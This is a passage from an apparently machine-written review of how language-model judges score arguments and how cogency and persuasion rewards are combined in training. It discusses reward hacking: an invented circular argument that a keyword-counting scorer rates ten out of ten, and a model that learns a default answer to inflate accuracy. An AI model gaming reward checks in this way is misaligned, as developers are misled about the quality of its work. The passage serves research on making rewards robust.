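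Newer studies mostly prompt a general-purpose language model to judge arguments. Ocampo and colleagues used 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, which crowdworkers had compared in pairs 13,952 times, each time picking the better argument or calling a tie. Their models made the same comparisons separately for logic, rhetoric and dialectic. They then converted the choices into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a strength, so that an argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four.

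The best judge was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that saw three worked examples per topic:

| Dimension | Correlation with human ranking | Same choice as human | Always choosing "A" | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.474 | 53.0% | 48.3% | 35.6% |
| Rhetoric | 0.476 | 52.8% | 45.6% | 35.7% |
| Dialectic | 0.469 | 53.0% | 46.8% | 36.1% |

The three rows are almost identical. The model may be equally good at judging each dimension, or it may give nearly the same verdict whichever one the prompt names. The percentages are only five to seven points higher than they would be if the model always chose the first argument. The paper describes the agreement as moderate, citing a Cohen's kappa of 0.493. But kappa should be about zero for random guessing, and the paper's random baseline gets 0.28 to 0.29, so the percentages are easier to interpret.

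Human disagreement limits how well any judge could do here. Only one crowdworker labelled each pair, so the labels don't show how often a second would have made the same choice. The models tested were also open-weight and some way behind the best available models, which may do better.

Judges had even more trouble with evidence in the Touché 2025 debating competition. One task was to decide whether debate replies followed four maxims of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice. Roughly, a reply should say enough but not too much (Quantity), be true and supported by evidence (Quality), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner). Quality is closer to factual accuracy than to cogency.

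In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) evaluated six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released in 2024 and 2025, as judges. The models' F1 scores were 0.88 to 0.90 on Relation but 0.21 to 0.29 on Quality. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when a judge approves few wrong replies and misses few right ones.

The contrast is partly due to how common good replies were. A baseline that approved every reply scored 0.87 on Relation, where the models barely beat it, and 0.38 on Quality, where it beat all of them. Replies that a model approved were less likely to meet the Quality standard than replies overall (15% to 18%, depending on the model, compared with about 24%).

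In one debate, a simulated user argued that the Earth is round. The system was supposed to challenge this claim but replied with more evidence for it. The official annotators failed this reply on all four maxims, but all six models passed it on all four. The models gave all four scores in a single response, which makes a halo effect more likely.

Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't fix this. The six models agreed closely with each other on Quality, especially those from the same company, but disagreed with the official labels. Miyaguchi and Johnston suggest splitting Quality into factuality, support from evidence, validity of reasoning and usefulness in the debate. Separate scores for cogency and accuracy would achieve part of that split.

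### Does asking about each quality separately help?

A judge can score several qualities separately and still have all the scores reflect one impression. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applies factor analysis to 12,000 judgments in which GPT-4o rated chatbot answers on five qualities. This method looks for a few underlying factors that could explain why scores move together. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same factor, with loadings of about 0.8 out of 1. Correctness also depended on a second factor (0.57), so GPT-4o did distinguish it from style to some extent.

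High correlations like these don't prove a halo effect, since careful writers may be both correct and stylish. Sunkavalli used a stricter test on the student essays. He removed the part of each sub-score predicted by the essay's overall quality and the judge's harshness, then checked whether the remainders were still correlated. They were when a model gave all its sub-scores in one response, but asking for each in a separate call halved the effect. The models' halo effect wasn't clearly worse than that of trained human raters.

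Scoring cogency and effectiveness in separate calls is a simple precaution against halo effects, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike documented in human ratings in 1920. For this reason, judges in the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) consider one criterion at a time.

A gate, such as a rule that drafts must score at least 0.6 for cogency, could become much stricter or looser when the developer upgrades the judge. In Sunkavalli's results, the average scores of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a scale from 0 to 1,000, although all 12 models ranked essays about equally well. Replacing one model with its successor shifted scores by up to 133 points. Scoring a fixed set of drafts with both versions would reveal the shift.

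### A cogency scorer that counts words

Some developers would rather avoid language-model judges, which are slow and hard to inspect. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, asked language models to turn written scoring criteria into short computer programs. One set of programs covers 14 of the dimensions in Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy, and the paper prints the cogency function that GPT-5.5 wrote. It awards up to ten points:

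| What the function looks for | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 40 words | 1 |
| A sign of a conclusion, such as "therefore" or "should" | 2 |
| Two signs of a premise, such as "because", "evidence" or "study" | 2 |
| Two linking words, such as "therefore" or "thus" | 2 |
| A sign of evidence, such as "research" or "according to" | 1 |
| A sign of an objection, such as "however" or "critics" | 1 |
| Enough words in common with the question | 1 |

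The function deducts points for some failings, such as having no visible conclusion. None of these checks tests whether a premise supports the conclusion. Some also match parts of words, so the function counts the "as" in "was" as a sign of a premise.

Even so, it ranks the two Mill Road drafts correctly. If the question is "Should the council lower the speed limit on Mill Road?", the collision-figures draft gets about five points and the Anna draft about one. An invented third draft does much better:

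> However loudly critics complain, the council should lower the speed limit on Mill Road because the evidence points to a lower speed limit. According to research, roads are roads and limits are limits. Therefore the limit on Mill Road is too high, and thus the council must lower it.

This gets ten out of ten despite being completely circular, since the function's check for circularity only looks for "because" used twice close together in a repetitive text. Training on this score would give a model no incentive to find better evidence about Mill Road, because it could raise the score just by adding "therefore" and "according to research".

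Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the weakness. On 94 test cases drawn from the 2017 corpus, the total score from GPT-5.5's 14 functions was higher for the better argument 81% of the time, and the best version by another model reached 91%. GPT-5.5 judging the arguments directly got 90%. People who write "because" and "therefore" in forum posts often do have reasons, so the words are a decent clue until a writer starts using them to score well. Dhole and colleagues warn that models could learn to trigger the functions without meeting the criteria, particularly if developers used the functions as rewards. They leave tests of this to future work.

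Anyone can at least read the programs and spot the problem, whereas a similar bias toward the word "therefore" would be harder to detect in a language-model judge.

### Training a scorer to ignore a confounder

If developers know which surface feature is skewing a scorer's ratings, they can try to train the scorer to ignore it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues did this for length in *ODIN* (2024). Human raters and language-model judges often prefer longer answers, so a reward model trained on their preferences tends to reward padding.

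ODIN's reward model has two outputs, or "heads", that share a network. Training pushes the sum of their scores to predict which of two answers people preferred. One additional training term pushes one head's score to correlate with answer length and the other's not to, and another keeps the heads from relying on the same features. The developers then discard the length head and train the language model on the other. This removed almost all of the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting language models improved.

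The same design could help with cogency, but rhetoric is much harder to isolate than length. A computer can count words exactly, whereas any measure of rhetorical effectiveness has the errors and halo effects described above. Effectiveness also partly depends on cogency, while length is mostly a nuisance, so forcing a cogency score to be uncorrelated with persuasiveness would train the scorer to disregard good reasons because they persuade people. And a developer of persuasive arguments wants both scores, so neither head can be thrown away.

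It seems safer to remove the influence of specific surface features, such as length, linking words and emotional vocabulary, and to train the scorer on matched pairs of drafts. One pair could present the Mill Road collision figures in dry prose and in warm prose, and both drafts should get the same cogency score. Another pair could use warm prose in both drafts but replace the collision figures with the road's age in one, which should lower that draft's score. Developers could also test any cogency scorer on these pairs before using it as a reward. GPT-5.5's function would fail a simple version of this test, because deleting "therefore" from a good argument can lower its score.

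## How can separate rewards be combined in training?

Even when cogency and effectiveness scores are good enough to train on, reinforcement learning needs a single number for each draft, which determines how much training raises or lowers that draft's probability. Developers can combine the two scores in several ways, and different methods can rank the same drafts differently even when the scores are the same.

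Three more invented drafts about Mill Road show how separate rewards can be combined. Draft A gives the collision figures in full but is hard to read. Draft B tells a harrowing story and gives almost no evidence. Draft C opens with a short story and then gives the main figures. The table shows their scores and three ways of combining them, with the winning total in bold.

| Draft | Cogency | Effect | Sum, equal weights | Sum, 70% on effect | Product |
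|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.360 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.625 | **0.755** | 0.285 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.700** | 0.700 | **0.490** |

### Weighted sums and products

A weighted sum is the simplest method. If *w* is the share of the weight that goes to effect, then:

reward = (1 − *w*) × cogency + *w* × effect

Equal weights are the obvious default, and the debating system InspireDebate uses them. In this example, draft C wins with equal weights. Draft A wins if effect has less than 40% of the weight, and draft B wins if effect has more than about 62%. A developer is unlikely to have a good reason for preferring 60% to 65%, yet C wins at 60% and B wins at 65%.

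In another example, draft D replaces C and scores 0.55 for cogency and 0.60 for effect. D is a reasonable compromise because A is much less persuasive and B is much less cogent, but no choice of weights picks it. A beats D whenever effect has less than 64% of the weight, and B beats D whenever effect has more than 42%, so at least one of them always beats D.

This happens because a weighted sum scores a mixture of drafts by its average. A model that writes A 42% of the time and B 58% of the time has the same average cogency as D (0.55) and a higher average effect (0.72). That might suit a campaign that only counts votes, but a resident who receives B is no better informed when a neighbour receives A.

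Multiplying the scores gives more help to the weaker quality:

reward = cogency × effect

Adding 0.1 to B's cogency raises its product by 0.095, while raising its effect to the maximum of 1.0 adds only 0.015. C has the highest product of the original three drafts. If D replaces C, A has the highest product (0.36 against D's 0.33). Raising each score to a power before multiplying weights the scores and can put D first, but only if effect's exponent is between about 55% and 57% of the sum of the two exponents.

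A product doesn't set a floor either. A draft with a cogency of 0.5 and a perfect score for effect would just beat C.

### Gates and penalties

A gate does set a floor. It pays for effect only if the draft is cogent enough:

reward = effect if cogency is at least *t*, otherwise 0

When *t* is 0.6, B gets no reward and C beats A by 0.7 to 0.4. If D replaces C and *t* is 0.5, D wins, which no weighted sum could achieve. In prover-verifier training, one model tries to convince another that its answers are right, and the reward for convincing similarly depends on whether the answers are correct.

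The gate depends on the checker's accuracy. Suppose the checker passes C 90% of the time, so that C earns 0.63 on average. B earns 0.95 each time it passes, so it earns more than C on average if it passes more than about 66% of the time. Even if B's pass rate starts well below that, it can rise during training, because the model is rewarded for any trick that gets a B-like draft past the checker. Adding a few uses of "therefore" may be enough.

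Gates also provide no training signal when every draft fails. If a model starts out writing only drafts like B, every reward in the group is zero, and so is every advantage. A small separate reward for cogency lets training favour the least bad drafts. If the developer adds 0.2 × cogency to the gated reward, failing drafts with cogency scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 receive 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so these small differences still produce full-sized advantages. With the gate at 0.5, D still scores higher than A and B under this rule.

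A penalty takes a fixed amount off for each fault that a judge detects:

reward = effect − penalty × number of detected faults

If B has one fault and C has none, the penalty must be larger than 0.25, which is B's lead over C in effect. A penalty of 0.3, the size used in the Old Bailey experiments, is just enough if the judge catches B's fault more than 83% of the time. A penalty of 1 would work even if the judge caught it only 26% of the time. But false alarms do more harm when the penalty is large. If the judge wrongly flagged C more than 30% of the time, a penalty of 1 would make the dull draft A score highest on average.

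If every draft in a GRPO group has one detected fault, a penalty for faults lowers every reward by the same amount and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Training then reinforces the most persuasive draft despite its fault, whereas a gate would not have favored any of the drafts.

### Constraints that adjust their own weight

A developer who wants a minimum level of cogency could set it as a constraint and let training find the weight needed to meet it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this method from robotics-style reinforcement learning to training on human feedback, to make a chatbot as helpful as possible without being harmful.

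Dai and colleagues first had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Workers marked each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 kinds of harm, then ranked pairs of answers on each quality. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when asked for one overall preference. The researchers then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the safety data, where a cost above zero means an answer is harmful.

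The weight on the cost is called a Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ. It rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while the model keeps within it. For arguments with a required average cogency of 0.6, a simple version is:

reward = effect + λ × (cogency − 0.6)

new λ = old λ + step × (0.6 − average cogency), but never below 0

Suppose the step is 0.1 and the model always writes whichever of A, B and C has the highest reward. At first λ is 0, so the model writes B. B's cogency is 0.3 below the limit, so λ rises by 0.03 after each batch. Once λ passes 0.625, the model switches to C. C's cogency is 0.1 above the limit, so λ falls by 0.01 per batch until the model switches back to B. The model settles into a cycle of three batches of C followed by one of B.

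A real model would change more gradually, but this mixture is also the mathematical optimum. With 75% C and 25% B, average cogency is exactly 0.6, which satisfies the constraint, and average effect is 0.76, compared with 0.70 for C alone. However, a quarter of the output is persuasive but unsound.

The faulty quarter may also be spread unevenly. If the average runs over many topics, a model could argue carefully where good evidence is plentiful and rely on stories where it is scarce, which may be where readers most need a limit.

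The multiplier has the same problem with D as the weighted sum, because at any moment it is a weight. If the model can write A, B or D and average cogency must reach 0.5, the best mixture is one-third A and two-thirds B, whereas a gate at 0.5 would always select D.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but they judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the expected cost instead. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) make the same substitution for the same reason in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, and extend the idea to DPO. Their method first trains a model on the reward preferences alone, then uses it to help train another model that balances reward against cost, without a separate cost model.

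One fairly simple way to make a required average stricter is to leave a margin. In their second and third rounds of training, Dai and colleagues required an average cost of −3 or less, although anything below zero counted as harmless. In the Mill Road example, raising the required average from 0.6 to 0.7 makes C alone the best choice. But the right margin depends on what drafts the model can write, which the developer won't know in advance.

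The other way is to limit how often drafts fail instead of setting a minimum for their average quality. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) does this by marking each output 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. A developer could then require that at most 1% of drafts score below 0.6 for cogency. An excellent draft can no longer make up for a terrible one, and B's share of the output drops from 25% to 1%. This seems much closer to what most developers would mean by a limit.

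After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful than the original. Each later round added new data and new attacks on the model, so the improvement wasn't all due to the adjustable weight. A more direct test compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low fixed weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and even the middle weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than the adjustable weight did, with GPT-4 as the judge.

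### Can a fixed penalty guarantee the limit?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that adjusting λ makes training unstable and meets the limit only on average over the course of training. They use a fixed penalty that applies only while the limit is broken. Translated to arguments, the training goal becomes:

average effect − λ × (shortfall in average cogency, or 0 if there is none)

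They prove that the best model under this rule violates the limit by at most a chosen amount if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by that amount. For example, if the effect reward can't exceed 1 and the developer will tolerate a violation of 0.05, a λ of 20 is enough. In practice, they use a moderate λ and don't calculate the bound.

The term "certifiable" overstates the guarantee, which applies only to the best possible model, and training may not find that model. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is still on an average, and argue that enforcing it on every output would make training brittle. In the Mill Road example, any λ above 0.625 leads to the same mixture of 75% C and 25% B.

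Pandit and colleagues' criticism of the cost model may matter more for arguments. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model partly on comparisons, so it learned to give one answer in a pair a higher cost even when both were safe. Pandit and colleagues show that this can make the model classify a safe answer as unsafe. They also found the model sensitive to keywords. For example, when a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, the answer was that you can't realistically do it without a lockpick and should call a locksmith, and the older cost model scored that answer as unsafe.

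A cogency checker trained on comparisons of which argument is better reasoned could have the same problem. Comparisons show which of two arguments is stronger, but a gate or constraint depends on whether an argument is strong enough. Pandit and colleagues instead train on a safe-or-unsafe label for each answer, and a developer could similarly ask raters whether each argument meets the standard for cogency.

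### Why the order of adding and normalising matters

The training algorithm can change the effect of the weights in any of these formulas. In Liu and colleagues' two-draft example, GRPO on summed rewards reinforced a draft that passed both tests no more strongly than one that passed a single test. GDPO restored the difference by normalising each reward before adding them. It finally rescales the results across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

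Liu and colleagues also tried a seemingly simpler fix, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, on a small model learning to use software tools. The model never learned the required output format. When trained with GDPO, it got the format right 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% for ordinary GRPO, and was also slightly more accurate.

For a group containing A, B and C, the two methods give these advantages, before GDPO's last step:

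| Draft | Total score | GRPO on the total | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| B | 1.25 | −0.87 | −0.12 |
| C | 1.40 | +1.09 | +0.28 |

GRPO and GDPO both favour C. GRPO pushes B down four times as hard as A, although A and B have almost the same total reward, while GDPO treats A and B as about equally lopsided.

Normalising each score before adding them also prevents the one with the widest spread from dominating the total. Suppose every draft in a group scores between 0.70 and 0.72 for cogency, while their effect scores run from 0.2 to 0.9. In a plain sum with equal weights, differences in the total come almost entirely from effect. GDPO gives the two scores equal influence, as the developer intended. But a difference of 0.02 in cogency may be only noise in the judge's scores, which GDPO would then amplify. A developer could reduce this risk by ignoring differences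 smaller than the judge's usual error.

The method also works with continuous scores, which are typical for cogency and effect. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to caption images with separate rewards for correctness, coverage and good writing, a rough parallel to soundness and style. Their small model improved on all three of their main benchmarks, which measured accuracy and completeness, usefulness for answering questions, and appeal in side-by-side comparisons. A rival model trained mainly for usefulness gained more on the question-answering benchmark (12.6 points against 5.0), but its captions became three times as long and lost 16.6 points on appeal. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate rewards.

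### When one reward is easier to earn

Weighting rewards can fail, even when the arithmetic is correct, if one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and a much easier one for keeping the response under 4,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments). In one model's training, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped.

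Reducing the weight on length hardly helped until the cut was large. For a model with 7 billion parameters, cutting the weight by 25% or 50% changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, while cutting it by 75% made a clear difference. So the easier reward doesn't dominate at every weight, but the weight can be a poor guide to which reward the model will optimise more.

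They then tried a gate that gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. The model also kept its ordinary reward for correctness, so it could learn from groups in which no answer earned the length reward. The table shows the results on AIME. Before this training, the model answered 55.4% of the problems correctly, but 85.6% of its answers were too long.

| Method | Length reward | Correct | Too long |
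|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Ungated | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Ungated | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate made both methods more accurate but also led to more long answers. On four other mathematics tests, the gains were smaller and less consistent. With GDPO, accuracy rose on two tests, stayed the same on one and fell by 0.4 points on the fourth. With GRPO, it fell on three and stayed the same on one. Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights had more predictable effects once the gate was added.

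Rhetorical effect may be easier for a model to improve than cogency, much as length was the easier reward in the mathematics experiments, though those experiments didn't test argument generation. A model can mention a grieving mother in any draft about Mill Road, whereas better reasoning may require evidence that is hard to find or doesn't exist. If so, halving the weight on effect might change little, and it would be safer to reward effect only once the draft is cogent.

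Cogency could also be the easier reward to earn. If the cogency checker mostly counts words like "because", a gate based on its score won't screen out bad arguments. A developer could check which score rises first in a short trial run, then read some of the drafts to see why.

### How the methods compare in practice

Driving provides one of the few direct comparisons. Girgis and colleagues trained a model to plan a car's route and scored it from 0 to 1 on a benchmark. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, goes the wrong way or runs a red light. Otherwise the score reflects qualities such as progress and comfort. The table shows results for difficult real scenes and for synthetic ones.

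| Training method | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal weights, added before normalising | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal weights, normalised before adding | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Hand-tuned weights, normalised before adding | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| The benchmark's own gated score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Constraints, added before normalising | 0.743 | 0.436 |
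| Constraints, normalised before adding | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Training directly on the gated score lowered the model's gated score. Girgis and colleagues explain that a single violation removes the whole reward, so the model learns little from a route that is nearly right. They got better results by requiring 99% compliance with each of three rules and letting the multipliers adjust.

The results also show why the order of adding and normalising rewards matters for constraints. Adding the rewards first made each multiplier's real influence depend on how widely its score varied compared with the total, so changing one multiplier changed the influence of all the others. At one point the weight on staying within the drivable area was almost at its maximum, and the model still didn't reach the target. Normalising the rewards before adding them fixed most of this.

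Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) study something closer to cogency in *Faithful GRPO*. They trained a model to write out its reasoning before answering questions about the positions of objects in images. When they rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting, accuracy improved, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one response, the reasoning concluded "lamp" but the answer given was "box".

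They tried several ways of adding rewards for consistency and for describing the image accurately:

| Training method | Correct answers | Reasoning contradicts answer |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for reasoning | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Rewards added before normalising | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Rewards multiplied before normalising | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Normalised separately, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Normalised separately, adjustable multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

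Accuracy did not fall as reasoning improved here, which is encouraging for improving cogency without giving up persuasion. Multiplying the rewards again did badly. Most of the improvement in the last two rows seems to come from normalising each reward separately, since fixed weights did slightly better on consistency than the adjustable multipliers, though slightly worse on accuracy. The sum and product used a different set of rewards from the last two methods, so the comparison isn't exact. But a run that normalised each reward separately and constrained only consistency also did well, with 66.2% correct and 0.5% contradictory.

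Different models judged consistency during training and graded the final results, which makes it less likely that the trained model had only learned one judge's quirks. However, the test checked only whether a response's answer followed from its reasoning, so a response could pass even if its reasoning was wrong about the image. An argument built on invented collision figures could pass the same test.

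### A gated reward for scientific argument

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, applied a gate to argument itself. They trained small Llama models on tasks such as finding claims in grant abstracts, deciding whether evidence supports a claim and writing rebuttals to peer reviewers. After supervised training on worked examples, they used GRPO with a weighted sum of four rewards:

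- **Correctness** measures agreement with the reference answer.
- **Faithfulness** uses a model that judges whether one text follows from another. Half of this score depends on whether the source supports the answer, 30% on whether the steps are consistent and 20% on whether the reasoning matches the answer.
- **Attribution** is the share of the reasoning that can be traced to the source.
- **Format** checks the layout of the response.

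They then multiply the total by a gate made of two S-shaped functions, each of which turns a number into a value between 0 and 1. If σ is that function:

gate = σ(0.2 × (reasoning length − target length)) × σ(8 × coverage of the source)

This works more like a gradual reduction in reward than a gate. Reasoning that falls ten units short of the target length keeps about 12% of its reward from the length part, and reasoning that exceeds it by ten keeps 88%. The coverage part reduces the reward much less. If coverage runs from 0 to 1, reasoning that has nothing in common with the source still keeps half its reward, because σ(0) is 0.5. At a coverage of 0.5, it keeps 98%. Neither part measures whether the reasons support the conclusion, so a long, irrelevant passage full of phrases from the source would score well.

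The full training programme brought large gains. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's much bigger o3 at telling whether an author's reply agreed with or disputed a reviewer's comment. To see what each reward contributed, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona retrained the smaller model with one missing. Removing correctness did the most damage, cutting accuracy at classifying evidence from 68.8% to 7.5%. Removing faithfulness, the reward closest to cogency, often *raised* the scores:

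| Task and measure | All four rewards | Without faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims, accuracy | 84.8% | 99.0% |
| Finding evidence, accuracy | 71.0% | 99.5% |
| Finding evidence, F1 | 43.2 | 33.3 |
| Classifying evidence, accuracy | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Identifying agreement or dispute, accuracy | 53.3% | 58.0% |
| Writing rebuttals, word overlap with human text | 14.8 | 20.7 |

Part of the apparent improvement is not real. In the evidence-finding test, the right answer was "not enough information" 98% of the time, so a model could score very well by always giving that answer. The fall in F1, which accounts for the rarer answers, suggests that the model learned to do roughly this.

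The higher rebuttal score is harder to interpret because it measures how closely the wording resembles what human authors wrote, and a rebuttal can resemble theirs without being well argued. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona kept the faithfulness reward because they expected it to reduce logical errors, but these measures can't show whether it did. They removed the rewards one at a time but never removed the gate, so the results don't show what the gate contributed. None of the four rewards measured persuasion, so training gave the model no incentive to get a persuasive but poorly reasoned draft past the gate.

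## What do fallacy training and accuracy rules achieve on their own?

A developer can target only the soundness of a model's arguments, not their persuasiveness, by training the model to avoid fallacies or telling it to use only accurate information. Both help, but fallacy training depends on distinguishing good reasoning from bad, which automatic detectors often fail to do, and a model that uses only accurate facts can still mislead people with them.

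### Training on deliberately bad arguments

In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2025) suspected that language models write bad arguments because they don't understand fallacies. They took 1,968 short arguments for or against a stated topic from an existing dataset, and had ChatGPT write four fallacious arguments on the same side as each one. Pairing each fallacious argument with its original gave 7,872 pairs for preference optimisation, with the original always marked as better.

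Each request to ChatGPT named one of 13 types of fallacy, defined it and gave examples. The types appeared about as often as in a collection of fallacies from the web, so 18% of the bad arguments were faulty generalisations, 12.3% were personal attacks and 2% were equivocations, which use a key term ambiguously. On the topic "Urbanization is terrible for the planet", for example, the better argument is "Urbanization increases pollution". One of the worse arguments presents a false choice between destroying the planet and hindering economic growth.

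The label "better" is clearer here than in a vote for the more convincing text. But the pairs differ in more than logic. ChatGPT wrote all the bad arguments and none of the good ones, and in the urbanisation pair the bad argument has 16 words and the good one has three. A model could therefore learn to prefer short texts that don't sound like ChatGPT. A classifier trained on the pairs spotted the fallacies with over 95% accuracy, which is suspiciously high. When three crowdworkers did the harder task of sorting 200 arguments by type of fallacy, a majority agreed on a label for only 47% of them.

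Standard preference optimisation also ignores which fallacy a bad argument commits. The team's own method, fallacy-informed preference optimisation (FIPO), adds a classification task:

total loss = preference loss + 0.3 × classification loss

A loss is a number that training tries to lower. The preference loss comes from contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a relative of DPO that does without the comparison to the starting model. For the classification loss, a small extra layer reads the model's internal state at the end of an argument and gives a probability to each of 14 labels, the 13 fallacies and "not a fallacy". For a pair whose bad argument commits fallacy *k*:

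classification loss = −*w*₀ × log(probability of "not a fallacy" for the good argument) − *w*ₖ × log(probability of *k* for the bad argument)

The weight *w*ₖ is the fallacy's share of the training data, and *w*₀ equals the smallest of those shares. The penalty for mislabelling a faulty generalisation is therefore nine times the penalty for mislabelling an equivocation. Faulty generalisations are also nine times as common, so their total weight is 81 times that of equivocations. Together, the fallacies carry nearly five times the weight of the good arguments, so catching fallacies can reduce the extra layer's training loss more than recognising sound reasoning can.

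The extra layer teaches the model recognition, as does the labelling task that Wei and colleagues added to their persuasion training. The layer never scores what the model writes, and it can improve the writing only because recognition and writing share most of the model's parameters.

### Fewer fallacies, but mostly of one kind

Mouchel and colleagues compared FIPO with four existing methods, using two models from 2023 with 7 billion parameters each. All the training began from a version that had already learned to imitate the good arguments. GPT-4 then looked for fallacies in arguments on 400 new topics:

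| Training method | Llama-2, arguments with a fallacy | Mistral, arguments with a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 34.5% | 32.5% |
| DPO | 31.0% | 33.8% |
| PPO, with a fallacy classifier as the reward | 26.0% | 29.0% |
| KTO, another preference method | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| CPO | 28.0% | 30.0% |
| FIPO | 17.0% | 19.5% |

FIPO roughly halved the fallacy rate for Llama-2, entirely by reducing faulty generalisations, which fell from 27.5% of arguments to 7%. All other fallacies together rose from 7% to 10%. The pattern was similar for Mistral. Appeals to emotion rose from 1% to 2.5% for Llama-2, but that is only from four arguments to ten.

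The weights seem to explain this. When the team gave every label the same weight, the fallacy rate was 29%, no better than CPO without a classification task. FIPO seems to have trained the models to avoid one very common mistake, which is useful but falls short of a general understanding of fallacies.

Even that lesson didn't transfer well. On 100 topics from Debatepedia, a debate website, 45% of the FIPO model's arguments contained a fallacy, compared with 58% after imitation alone and 44% with KTO. Faulty generalisations were about as common as before training (18% against 17%), and appeals to emotion rose from 7% to 12%. The overall rate fell mainly because the model stopped making irrelevant arguments.

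A prompt did nearly as well as the training. In a preliminary test on 100 topics, Mouchel and colleagues gave the original Llama-2 a definition of logical fallacies and two examples, and told it to avoid fallacies. Its fallacy rate fell from 55% to 21%, and Mistral's fell from 38% to 18%. The topics differ from those in the main test set, so these rates aren't strictly comparable with the training results, but a developer would want to try the prompt first.

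Crowdworkers in the study compared arguments from the trained Llama-2 models with arguments from the imitation-only version, choosing whichever better addressed the topic and took the required side. They did not report whether an argument had changed their mind, so the study did not measure persuasiveness. They preferred FIPO's argument 46% of the time and the imitation-only version's 23% of the time, and the rest were ties. CPO won a little more often (50.3%) but lost much more often (40.3%). Raising the weight on classification above 0.3 removed more fallacies but made the arguments win fewer comparisons, which suggests that avoiding fallacies beyond some point made the arguments worse in other ways.

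An argument can also avoid fallacies without being cogent. In a 2024 version of the same paper, one output arguing against letting companies decide workers' pay reads, in full, "Compensation should not be decided by companies." The paper classes this as free of fallacies, which is fair because the output gives no reasons that could be bad. Yet it classes another bare assertion, "Surrogacies are not safe", as a faulty generalisation. It also classes the FIPO model's argument against surrogacy as free of fallacies, although that argument begins with a sweeping claim, "Surrogates have no legal rights over their own bodies", and gives no evidence for it. The training did not check whether such claims were true.

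GPT-4's labels are the other weak point. Crowdworkers endorsed 95.5% of them by majority vote, but they only had to agree or disagree with each label, which is much easier than finding the fallacy themselves.

### False alarms from fallacy detectors

Fallacy detectors often flag valid arguments as fallacious. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, measured this on 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, half valid and half fallacious. The test was deliberately hard, with about 60% of the valid arguments containing phrases that detectors tend to associate with fallacies, such as "experts say" and "therefore".

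The first detector was DeBERTa, a language model trained on news comments that people had labelled for eight fallacies. It flagged 96 of the 150 valid arguments, or 64%. One of these arguments was that studies show exercise improves heart health, "therefore I should start going to the gym more often".

To correct this, GPT-4 wrote 703 pairs of arguments with similar wording but different logic. The valid half of one pair reads "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours, so he is probably hungry." The other half keeps the opening but concludes that he must be a terrible guitar player. Since "so" appears in both, it no longer helps the detector to separate them. Singh added three copies of every pair to the training data, and false alarms fell to 26.7%. The table also shows Llama models that had no special training and simply answered a prompt:

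| Detector | Valid arguments flagged | Fallacies missed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, news comments only | 64.0% | 16.0% |
| DeBERTa, with one copy of the pairs | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| DeBERTa, with three copies of the pairs | 26.7% | 4.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, simple question | 54.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, simple question | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, clearer instructions | 9.3% | 2.0% |
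| Llama, 70 billion parameters, clearer instructions | 18.7% | 1.3% |

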